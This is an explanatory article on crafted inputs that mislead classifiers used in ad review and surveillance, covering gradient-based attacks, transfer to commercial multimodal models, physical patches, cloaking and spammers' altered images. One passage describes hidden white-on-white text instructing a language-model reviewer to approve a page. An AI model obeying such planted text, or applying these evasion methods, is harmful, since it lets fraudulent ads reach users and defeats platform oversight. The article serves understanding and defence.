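# Crafted inputs that mislead AI classifiers in advertising and surveillance

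## What the classifiers do and who gains when they are wrong

Advertising platforms, police forces and intelligence agencies collect far more images, web pages and records of behaviour than their staff could review, so they sort most of this material with classifiers. A classifier is a trained program that assigns a label to an input, such as "breaks the rules" for an advertisement, "contains a person" for a video frame or "suspected fraud" for an account. Some people who benefit from wrong labels design images, pages, objects or conduct to cause them. Researchers call the study of these attempts and the defences against them adversarial machine learning.

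### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers. A classifier uses parameters learned from labelled examples to combine those numbers into a score for how strongly the photograph resembles the class the operator is looking for. The operator sets a threshold and acts on every photograph that scores above it, for example by rejecting an advertisement or sending the picture to an analyst.

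A false negative is an input in the sought class that scores too low, so the system misses it, while a false positive is an input outside the class that scores high enough to be flagged. With a given classifier, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says anomaly detection in computer security needs very low rates of both errors, and warns that trying to achieve this makes the models more vulnerable to attack.

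The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, meaning how common the sought class is. Suppose a system examines 10 million images a day, and 1,000 of them belong to that class. If the classifier flags 99% of those 1,000 and only 0.1% of the rest, it raises 990 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so a reviewer who opens an alarm finds a sought image only 9% of the time.

The operator could raise the threshold. If that cut wrong alarms to a tenth and lowered the share of sought images found to 90% (invented figures, like the others), there would be 900 right alarms and 1,000 wrong ones a day, so nearly half of all alarms would be right. But the system would miss 100 sought images a day instead of 10. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a wrong alarm does. A wrong alarm may mean an appeal and a lost day of sales for an advertiser,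 or an arrest for someone wrongly matched to a watch list.

This arithmetic assumes that nobody is trying to beat the system, because the 99% is an average over images that nobody designed to escape it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that developers normally measure error rates on test inputs drawn independently from the same source as the training data, whereas an attacker can send unusual inputs that the source would hardly ever produce. The attacker can also search for one input that the classifier gets wrong and send it repeatedly. A classifier that misses one sought image in a hundred may therefore miss every image from one determined sender.

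### Where advertising and surveillance use them

The largest use in advertising is ad review, in which a platform checks an advertisement and its landing page, the page that opens when somebody clicks. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, its review relies primarily on automated tools, starts before an advertisement runs and usually ends within 24 hours. It may cover the images, video, text, targeting information and landing page, and Meta can repeat it at any time. Google also weighs the advertiser's conduct. Its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* lists account age, behavioural cues and campaign patterns among the signals its Gemini models analyse. Other classifiers build profiles of users, predicting from their browsing and purchases which advertisements they are likely to respond to. Others look for fraud, for example by separating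 real customers' clicks from clicks that a program generates to run up an advertiser's bill. Some ad blockers also use classifiers, but on the reader's behalf, to try to recognise advertisements and remove them.

In surveillance, detectors find people, faces and vehicles in video, and face recognition compares a face with a list of known ones. Analysts of satellite and aerial images use classifiers to pick out aircraft, ships or new buildings across areas too large to search by eye. Image-matching programs compute a short code from each picture and compare it with the codes of pictures already known to be illegal. They also use a threshold, which determines how similar two codes must be to count as a match. Other classifiers score records of behaviour, such as payments, journeys and contacts, for signs that somebody merits a closer look.

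Outsiders rarely learn how often any of these systems err. Google publishes some figures for ad review. It says that in 2025 it caught over 99% of policy-violating advertisements before anyone saw them, and TechRadar's *Google claims Gemini AI helped it block over 8.3 billion malicious ads* gives the total blocked or removed that year. If both figures describe the same pool, the remaining 1% could be as many as 83 million advertisements. The percentage also leaves out violations that nobody ever recognised, because Google cannot count them. Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*, reported an outside check in which researchers ran 188,000 advertisements through Gemma, Google's openly available model, and found thousands of suspect ones that had already passed review. That count includes Gemma's own false positives unless people checked the results. As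 for false positives in Google's own review, Google's *Ads Safety Report* claims an 80% fall in incorrect suspensions of advertisers, but that percentage does not show how many businesses the company still suspends by mistake.

### Who gains from which error

A false negative helps a scammer whose ad is under review, a wanted man in view of a face recognition camera, an army that has parked its aircraft under a satellite's path, and a publisher whose advertisements an ad blocker would otherwise remove. A false positive helps somebody who wants to frame a rival, because the platform may penalize the rival's harmless page or account if it looks like a violation.

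Which error is useful depends on what the classifier is meant to find, even when the technology is the same. A camera that checks faces against a watch list is meant to find suspects, so a person trying to beat it wants to be missed. A camera at the door of a secure building is meant to find authorised staff, so an intruder wants a false positive. The intruder's task is harder because, as Goodfellow notes, the system has to identify him as a particular person with a right to enter, not just as somebody else. Researchers call an attack targeted if it needs one specific wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. People who feed false behaviour to an advertising profile because they dislike being profiled may be content with any wrong answer, and what they do is not criminal.

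Security researchers classify these aims using older categories. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, defines an integrity attack as one that causes false negatives, and an availability attack as one that causes errors of both kinds until the system is effectively unusable. Framing fits neither definition very well, because it needs one false positive against one victim while the rest of the system keeps working. NIST defines integrity attacks more broadly, as any attack that forces a model to produce the predictions its attacker wants, which includes framing.

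Low base rates make the availability attack more serious than it may seem. In the example above, reviewers already open about ten wrong alarms for every right one. If somebody sent in 20,000 harmless images built to trigger the alarm, the classifier would still find the 990 sought images, but reviewers would have nearly three times as many alarms to check, and only about 3% would be right. A tired operator might well raise the threshold, which would produce more false negatives and so help other senders evade detection.

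### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

A crafted input is an image, page, object or record of behaviour designed to make a classifier give a wrong output. Researchers mostly call it an "adversarial example", but they use the term in different ways. NIST describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample but altered to change the prediction, which suggests a photograph with a perturbation, a computed change often too small for people to notice. Goodfellow, who coined the term, now prefers a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds. His example is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The wider definition suits advertising better, because a scammer writes the whole page and has no original to stay close to.

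An attacker can mislead a finished model through the input it is given, which is called evasion, or mislead a model during training through the data it learns from, which is called poisoning. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against a spam filter. The distinction is less clear in a business that keeps retraining its models on what users do, because a faked browsing history that is an input today may become training data next month.

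Researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and, in NIST's strict version, everything else about the system, including its training data. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to find out how badly a system could fail. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model measures, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. They doubt that anyone attacks without knowing something about at least one of these. Someone trying to evade a malware detector, for example, knows at least that it is meant to detect malware, and has to find out roughly what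 it examines, or the changes they make will have no effect.

The term "black-box" covers many different situations. Goodfellow complains that papers use it inconsistently, and *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) warns that the division into white and black boxes can mislead. For example, an advertiser whose ad Meta rejects can edit it and submit it again, and Meta reviews the result as a new ad. The advertiser never sees a score but gets a verdict each time, and so can learn by trial and error. A man who walks past a police camera in a patterned shirt is also a black-box attacker, but he can't learn this way because he gets no verdict unless officers stop him.

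### How the worry arose

Spam filters were the first targets. NIST traces early instances of evasion to theoretical work of 1988, but Biggio and Roli date the start of the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could trick a spam filter and leave the message readable. Spammers were doing much the same without the theory, misspelling words that filters associated with spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began to put the message inside a picture, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, so spammers added random noise to their images.

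In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a photograph in a way no person could see would make an object-recognition neural network label a lion as a library. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) looked instead for pictures that meant nothing to people but that a network would label with near-certainty.

The main network tested was AlexNet, a well-known network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A program generated an image, altered it at random and ran the new version through the network. Whenever the new version scored higher for some class than any earlier image had, the program kept it as the best image for that class and went on altering. Altering individual pixels produced images that looked like television static, and these mostly failed to fool the network. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the classes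 was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. A second method, which favoured regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. A simpler network that read handwritten digits was even easier to fool, and classified static as digits with 99.99% confidence after fewer than 50 rounds.

In *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns*, written for Cornell University, Steele (2015) reported Yosinski's explanation that the network had learned to tell fire trucks apart from the other classes without learning what a fire truck looks like. Yellow and black stripes were enough for an image to be classified as a school bus. AlexNet also had no "none of these" option, so Nguyen and colleagues retrained it with an extra class for fooling images. The median confidence that new fooling images could reach fell from 88.1% to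 11.7%. The same remedy failed with the digit network, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

The experimenters had advantages that an attacker may lack. They could show the network as many images as they liked and read its exact score each time, and they fed it image files directly, with no camera, distance or bad light in between. Both their findings and the paper's warnings concern false positives. In the paper's hypothetical examples, a security camera with face or voice recognition accepts noise in place of a person, and a web page's background pattern, unnoticed by visitors, causes an image-based search engine to mistake what the page is about. The paper also mentions driverless cars.

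Those warnings do not mention safe-search filters, which keep pornography out of search results. That worry came from press coverage. In Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015), reprinted from Wired that January, the journalist remarked how easily pornography might slip through such filters, while Clune confirmed only that face recognition used the same technology and had the same weakness. By March, Yosinski was raising safe search himself in the Cornell release. To get past the filter, a picture must still look pornographic to people while the classifier takes it for something innocent. The altered lion is a better precedent for this than the experiment's meaningless patterns, which do not show that it can be done.

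The same release quoted Fred Schneider, a computer security specialist at Cornell, who thought wrongdoers might get automated systems to give "carefully crafted wrong answers to certain questions". His two examples were a web advertiser deciding which advertisement to show someone on Facebook and an intelligence agency deciding whether an activity is suspicious. In early 2015 these were guesses about where the weakness would matter, and neither the paper nor the coverage described an attack on a working advertising or intelligence system.

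## How crafted inputs are made

The experimenters who fooled AlexNet altered images at random and kept the versions that scored higher, repeating this for thousands of rounds. Someone with a copy of the model can skip most of that work by calculating which changes will raise the score.

### The attacker's problem

The calculation uses the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. If x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, y is its true label and d is the change, the attacker's problem is to

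find the d that maximises L(x + d, y), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel i.

Here L is the loss and e is the most that any one pixel may change. If black is 0 and white is 1, an e of 0.02 lets the attacker brighten or darken each pixel by up to about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the loss for the label they want instead of maximising it for the true one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers on defences that use some version of this problem, usually starting from an image drawn at random from the test data.

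There are far too many possible changes to try them all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a shortcut that uses the gradient, a list showing how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. If the loss rose in a straight line, the best change would push every pixel by the full amount e in whichever direction raises it:

d = e × sign(gradient of L at x).

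The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry in the gradient. The procedure that computes gradients during training also computes this one, in a single pass, so the attack takes very little computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits with e set to 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits easily because the images are almost pure black and white. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors got 99% of the altered digits wrong. A neural network that sorted all ten digits got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to alter the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time.

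The loss of a real network does not rise in a straight line for long, so a direction that helps at the start may stop helping further on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

next x = clip(current x + a × sign(gradient at current x)).

The step a was one brightness level out of 255, and "clip" pulls back any pixel that has moved more than e from its original value. With e at 16 levels, the attack took 20 steps. A targeted version moved each image towards the class the network considered least likely, so a dog might be labelled an aeroplane. In one sample of 102 images, the network labelled 1% correctly after the targeted attack, compared with 36% after the one-step attack with the same e.

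### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows where the effect comes from. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The total is a score in log-odds, which the formula 1/(1 + exp(−score)) converts to a probability. An image that scores −1 has a 27% probability of belonging to the class being detected.

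The attacker now adds 0.02 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.02 from every pixel with a negative one. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together raise it by 2.0, from −1 to +1. The probability rises from 27% to 73%. An attacker who wanted a false negative could reverse all the signs and lower an image's probability from 73% to 27%.

If the attacker instead chose at random whether to brighten or darken each pixel by 0.02, about half the changes would raise the score and half would lower it, so they would mostly cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, which is 100 here, so the score would move by about 0.02 and the probability would barely change.

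With n pixels of equal weight, a crafted change is therefore about √n times as effective as a random one of the same size, or 10 times for a picture of 100 pixels and 1,000 times for a picture of a million. Good results on noisy images are thus very weak evidence that a classifier can handle crafted ones. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by training their digit network on images with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. Depending on the kind of noise, the network still got 86.2% or 90.4% of the crafted digits wrong, about the same as without the extra training.

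They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear classifier. Later evidence casts doubt on that part of the argument. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were right, an image and its altered version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that a network bends more along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The sums above are exact for a linear classifier but only a guide to how small changes can build up in a deep network.

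### Attacking a model nobody can see

An advertiser does not have a copy of the platform's classifier, but can craft an image against a different model and hope that it also misleads the platform's. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this transfer by supposing that models trained for the same task learn similar weights. In the example above, suppose that a second classifier's weights match the sign of the first's for 75% of the pixels. The crafted change then pushes the second score up on 7,500 pixels and down on 2,500. The net rise is 1.0, which is half the effect on the original model but still fifty times the effect of random changes.

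"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared a digit-recognition network with simpler models. When the network and a nearly linear model both misread a crafted digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. With a model of a very different kind, the figure was 54.3%. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would produce a match about 11% of the time.

An attacker can also learn from repeated queries. If the system returns a score, the attacker can search as the AlexNet experimenters did, keeping each change that helps. Testing the 10,000 pixels one at a time would take 10,000 queries, so practical methods alter many pixels at once and estimate a useful direction from the results. If the system returns only a decision, most small changes don't alter it, so the attacker learns only from inputs close to the threshold. Every query also risks exposure. Gilmer and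 colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user for their first attempt to upload a prohibited picture, which would leave no chance to search.

Transfer requires no queries, so it matters most where a platform watches for repeated attempts. Researchers have recently tested it on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The Gemini models that Google uses in ad review can do this. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target pictures. They altered each photograph, by at most 16 brightness levels per pixel, until five openly available image models represented it much as they represented its target. Then they asked commercial models to describe each altered photograph in no more than 25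 words.

An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o scored the similarity between the attacked model's descriptions of the crafted input and the target at 0.5 or higher. The average success rate was 75% on six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On five newer models in August 2026, the average was 67%, with rates from 56% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Some older methods had almost stopped working. Two that Jia and colleagues reran succeeded less than 1% of the time on the first six models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that another, M-Attack, had succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o, but it averaged 35% in Jia and colleagues' tests. Zhao and colleagues built an improved version and report success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on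 Claude Sonnet 5.5. So newer models have become harder to mislead with any given method, but better methods have reversed much of the drop in success rates.

These rates do not carry over directly to ad review or surveillance. A description that shares its main subject with the target may still mention whatever the attacker wanted to hide, and ad review does not rely on the picture alone. Neither team attacked a working review system, but they showed that an attacker can, most of the time, make a current commercial model give a wrong description of the attacker's choosing without sending it any trial images.

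### Surviving the printer and the camera

Both teams improved transfer by averaging. Zhao and colleagues noticed that two overlapping crops of one photograph could give almost unrelated gradients, so a change that worked on one crop had little effect on the next. They averaged the gradients over many crops to keep what the crops had in common. Jia and colleagues averaged over copies with different brightness and colour balance. In a smaller test with 100 pairs per model, leaving out this step cut their success rate from 86% to 68%.

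An attacker who wants a pattern to work in front of a camera has a similar problem, because every photograph differs a little in angle, distance and light. Kurakin and colleagues made no allowance for these differences at first. They printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, cropped the pictures from the photographs and gave them to the network they had crafted the changes for. The table gives the share of images that the network labelled correctly, with e at 16 levels and 102 randomly chosen images for each method.

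| Method | Altered image files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The crude one-step change kept almost all of its effect after the images were printed and photographed. The method that worked best on image files lost most of its effect, presumably because the printer and camera blurred the fine adjustments between pixels that it relied on. In separate tests on image files, changing the brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of those made in many steps.

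The phone pointed roughly straight at the page throughout, so the experiment says little about a camera high on a wall. It also assumed full knowledge of the network, apart from a demonstration in which a few prints misled a phone app that used a different model. Kurakin and colleagues expected better results from attackers who allowed for the camera while crafting the change, and later researchers did this by averaging over transformations. The attacker's problem becomes

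find the d that maximises the average of L(t(x + d), y) over many random transformations t.

Each transformation t simulates a change in how the classifier sees the object, such as a tilt, a shadow, a different distance or some blur. A pattern that works only at one exact angle scores poorly on average, so the search tends to produce bolder patterns that work across the whole range. The result depends on how well the simulated changes match real conditions, so a pattern crafted for indoor light and slight tilts may fail on a wet street at night.

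To make an adversarial patch, the attacker alters a small area of the scene as much as they like and leaves the rest alone. In the linear example, a 20-by-20-pixel square covers 4% of the image. Changing each of its 400 pixels by 0.5 moves the score by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.0, the same amount as the faint change to all 10,000 pixels. That patch would work in only one position, because every pixel has its own weight. Image networks detect the same features anywhere in a picture, so an attacker can include random positions and backgrounds in the average to get a patch that works in many places. Anybody can see the patch, but it may look like a sticker or a pattern on a shirt.

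### Must the change be small?

Patches don't fit well with the idea that an adversarial example is a photograph with an invisible alteration. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, adopt Goodfellow's broad definition, which depends on the attacker's intention, and ask what different attackers have to preserve. A person who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but his viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border. A spammer only has to get the advertisement across. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that the guards don't find suspicious, and a thief unlocking a stolen phone in private doesn't have to worry about appearances. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real case in which the attacker needed a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found none that convinced them.

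They also object that subtle attacks often take more effort than crude ones. Researchers had altered stop signs with computed stickers to mislead driverless cars, but someone who wanted a car to miss a stop sign could cover it with a bag or knock it down.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a related argument about optimisation in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, the imitation websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 of these pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found tricks that had been familiar for decades. In a 2021 contest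 to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on what they knew about such pages. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, so a low query count did not mean they had worked quickly.

This evidence has a gap because the company supplied the pages that scored near the threshold. A page optimised well enough to look thoroughly harmless would have scored far from it and might not have been included. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for programs that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than reporting a new search. Since 2022 the technical route has also become easier, because anyone can download capable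 image models to craft inputs against, and Jia and colleagues have published their code.

Those who study optimised attacks reply that they are measuring the worst case. If an expert with the model's parameters can't find a harmful change within the limit e, a scammer who is guessing probably won't either. Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best at each step, which would exploit the same weaknesses more slowly. Goodfellow added his own dissent to the paper he wrote with Gilmer. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models, and that the gradient-sign method finds errors of that kind.

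The reply holds only for attackers who stay within the limit. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and that nobody had yet beaten within that limit. When they left the digit alone but changed the background freely, the classifier got every image wrong. They also drew random lines across the digits, using no knowledge of the model, and typically needed six tries to cause an error. A worst-case score is useful for comparing two models under the same limit, but it is little help in predicting what a scammer will send, because scammers have no reason to respect that limit.

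The choice of definition makes a practical difference in four cases:

- **A disguise.** A man on a watch list wears a false beard and heavy glasses to get past a face recognition camera. The change is large and obvious, so the narrow definition excludes it. The wide one includes it, since he designed his appearance to make the classifier miss him.
- **A decoy.** An army parks an inflatable aircraft on a runway, and a classifier labels the satellite image "aircraft". A human analyst might do the same. Whether the label is wrong depends on whether it means "looks like an aircraft" or "is one". Intention is also uncertain, because armies built decoys to deceive people long before they had classifiers to deceive. Tyres laid on the wings of a real aircraft raise the same doubt.
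- **A swapped page.** In page cloaking, an advertiser shows the platform's reviewer a harmless page and sends the public to a fraudulent one. The classifier labels the page it received correctly, so on either definition there is no adversarial example, and yet the fraud gets through. It counts as a crafted input only if the "input" is the whole advertisement and the "classifier" is the whole review process. Gilmer and colleagues accept that when an attacker can succeed without causing a labelling error, studying labelling errors may miss the real problem. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice they are parts of larger systems.
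- **A hidden instruction.** An advertiser adds white text on a white background telling a language model to approve the page. People see no difference, which seems to fit the narrow definition, but a program that reads the page's text receives a whole new sentence. The wide definition covers it easily. The attack works because the model may obey the material it is supposed to judge, and training a model to withstand small changes in pixels does nothing to prevent that.

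## Getting a forbidden advertisement past automated review

A scammer who wants to advertise on Google, Facebook or Instagram must pass a series of checks. Classifiers do most of the checking, but the platform decides which page they analyze, what its rules forbid and what happens after a bad score. Any of these can let a forbidden advertisement through, so a published scam does not prove that anyone misled a classifier.

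### From submission to display

Review starts with the advertiser's account. Google has verified the identity of most of its advertisers, while Meta lets many people buy advertisements with little more than a name and a birthdate. The advertiser then submits text, pictures and a link to the landing page, and software checks them against the platform's rules. Keerat Sharma, who runs ads safety at Google, told the Associated Press that analysing an ad's contents used to take from a few seconds to several minutes and can now take milliseconds, according to WTOP News' *AI is a gold mine for spammers and scammers* (2026). By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most of its responsive search ads, a common text format, as soon as they were submitted, and it planned to do the same for other formats.

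Automated review also assesses the advertiser. Search Engine Journal describes ALF, a Google model that estimates whether a business has malicious intent, using billing history, account details and other data. An advertiser can hide one or two malicious pictures among thousands, which had overwhelmed Google's previous system. Suppose a system scored 1,000 pictures separately and averaged the results. If 999 harmless pictures scored 0.01 and one fraudulent picture scored 0.99, the average would be 0.011, so close to an honest account's 0.01 that the scammer would get through even though every picture had been scored correctly.

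An ad that passes review starts running, but the platform may check it again later, and users can report it. Google says it acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024.

Google blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up from 5.1 billion the year before. It linked 602 million of the 2025 ads to scams. The rise could mean that Google caught a larger share of bad ads or that people submitted more of them, and the totals don't show which. Google's 99% figure is the share of detected violations that it stopped before the ads ran. Counting undetected violations could lower that share a lot. Suppose Google stopped 8.22 billion ads before they ran, removed 0.08 billion afterwards and missed another billion. It would report 99%, but the true share would be 88%. A platform that never checked ads once they were running could report 100%.

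### How certain Meta has to be

In November 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents about fraud on the company's platforms (the series is reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Suspects below that threshold can keep advertising but must pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents presented a selective view of the company's approach. He also said tests in the months after the higher charges began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

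A threshold this high makes the attacker's job easier, because an advertiser can avoid a ban without looking honest. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 3.476 for 97% and 2.752 for 94%. An advertiser at 97% therefore has to lower the log-odds score by only about 0.72 to avoid a ban. Reaching even odds, or 50%, would take a shift of 3.48, nearly five times as much. In the linear image classifier described earlier, changing every pixel by less than two of its 255 brightness levels would move the score by 0.72.

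This is only an illustration. Meta does not publish the inputs to its fraud score, and they probably include conduct that an advertiser can't change as freely as pixels. An advertiser at 94% also still pays a higher price, which cuts into its profits.

The threshold also shows how Meta weighs missed frauds against wrongful bans. Meta doesn't ban advertisers who score 94%, though if the estimates are accurate, about 940 of every 1,000 are frauds and 60 are honest. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers was told to avoid actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue, including revenue lost from harmless ads blocked by mistake. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

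Other rules can keep an ad running after the software has flagged it. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, and when its software flags an ad from their accounts, the ad stays up until an employee reviews it, which may take days or never happen. Horwitz tested this in November 2025. When he first ran ads without an agency, Meta's systems shut down the flagged ones immediately. He then rented agency accounts through resellers, told them he intended to break the rules, and submitted ads offering a return of 10% a week. The ads began to go live within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users. Horwitz does not report whether the software flagged these ads too, but under the agency rules a flag alone would not have stopped them.

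Some scams don't break the platform's rules. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff decided that only 23% violated its policies. A classifier that applied those policies perfectly would have let about 112 of the scams through.

Meta's staff estimated in December 2024 that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Reuters found that much of the fraud came from advertisers whom Meta's warning systems had already flagged. Meta let those advertisers' ads run because it wanted more certainty before acting.

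Outside measurements are hard to reconcile with that estimate. The security company Gen Digital collected running ads through Meta's service for public scrutiny of ads. Phonandroid's *Des publicités Google piégées échappent aux contrôles grâce à cet outil pirate* gives figures that appear to come from the same study. Of 14.57 million ads in Europe and the UK, a third had links to scams, phishing or malicious software, and the ads appeared on screens over 304 million times in 23 days. That is about 13 million times a day, less than a thousandth of Meta's worldwide estimate. Europe's share of Meta's users is far too large for the difference in region to explain the gap, so the two figures must measure different things. Neither figure shows how the ads got past review.

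### Altered pictures on two Chinese platforms

Better evidence on the methods comes from *Stealthy Porn*, a 2019 study in which Yuan, Tang and colleagues looked for pornographic pictures that spammers had altered to get past detectors. The spammers used them to promote sex apps, gambling sites and other illicit products on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. Both platforms forbid pornography, but the pictures were in ordinary posts and comments, so they did not have to pass the review that a paid advertisement would.

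Between March and August 2018, the researchers collected 4,042,698 pictures and searched them with a program, Malèna. It kept only pictures containing text or a QR code, since a promotion is useless without contact details. It then checked each person in a picture separately for sexual content. A spammer has to leave something recognisable to attract customers, and checking one person at a time reduced the influence of the spammer's changes to the rest of the picture. The researchers ran the pictures Malèna flagged through four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. They counted a picture as an altered promotion if at least one detector missed it.

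This produced 4,353 pictures, of which 35.6% beat all four detectors. Yahoo's detector did best, catching 39.7%, and Clarifai's did worst, at 28.5%.

These figures make the detectors look worse than they were. The sample left out any altered picture that all four caught, so every picture in it had beaten at least one of them. If the spammers had posted another 4,353 pictures that all four detectors caught, including them would cut the share that beat every detector to 17.8% and raise Yahoo's detection rate to about 70%. The researchers also couldn't collect anything that the platforms had blocked at upload or deleted too quickly. So the study shows that thousands of altered pictures could beat common detectors, but not how likely a new one was to succeed.

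Malèna's errors could also have raised the 35.6%. In a test on 500 pictures that people had labelled, half of them altered promotions, it flagged 233, 212 of them correctly. Its false positives included athletes, comic books and photographs of hands and feet. If Malèna flagged a harmless picture, the other detectors would correctly let it pass, and the study would count that as a successful evasion. If 9% of the 4,353 pictures were such mistakes, the share of actual altered promotions that evaded all four detectors would be about 29%. Yuan and colleagues call the pictures "confirmed", so they may have removed these mistakes.

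The alterations were easy to see. Spammers added noise to nearly half of the pictures, covered parts of about a third, and rotated, blurred or recoloured others. These changes didn't matter to the spammers as long as viewers could still recognise the offer and read the contact details.

Yuan and colleagues also tested why such crude changes worked. They applied five kinds of distortion, at four strengths, to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and ran the results through Google's and Yahoo's detectors. With suitable settings, all five kinds made the pictures harder to detect. Both detectors seemed to rely partly on skin colour, which recolouring removes. The first layer of Yahoo's network detects edges, which noise and blur made less distinct. Faint random noise mostly cancels out, as it did in the linear example, but these spammers could add as much noise as their customers would tolerate.

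The spammers could also tolerate failures, because they had so many accounts and picture variants that no single picture had to stay up for long. The largest campaign used 1,325 pictures and 1,314 accounts, and all but 87 of the pictures were variants of a single image. Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts in the study by the end of August 2018.

The researchers then looked for the kind of attack that laboratories study, a picture with almost invisible changes that still beat all four detectors, and found none. To check that Malèna wasn't missing such pictures, they made 200 with an established optimisation method aimed at Yahoo's detector. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, and Malèna found 196. They concluded that spammers were probably using a fixed set of distortions rather than computing gradients. That seems right for most of the campaigns they saw, but a picture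 optimised against only one platform's detector might have failed against the other three, and the search would not have counted it.

It's unclear how far the results apply to other platforms or to current detectors. A smaller check of 80,000 pictures on Twitter found only six altered promotions, about one-fourteenth the rate on the Chinese platforms. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, which gives spammers more reason to disguise what they post. The detectors date from 2018, and Google now uses its Gemini models in ad review. Later counts of scam ads on Meta and Google can't be used to update the 35.6% figure, because they cover ads that got through review and didn't involve testing altered pictures against several detectors.

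### Text addressed to the reviewer

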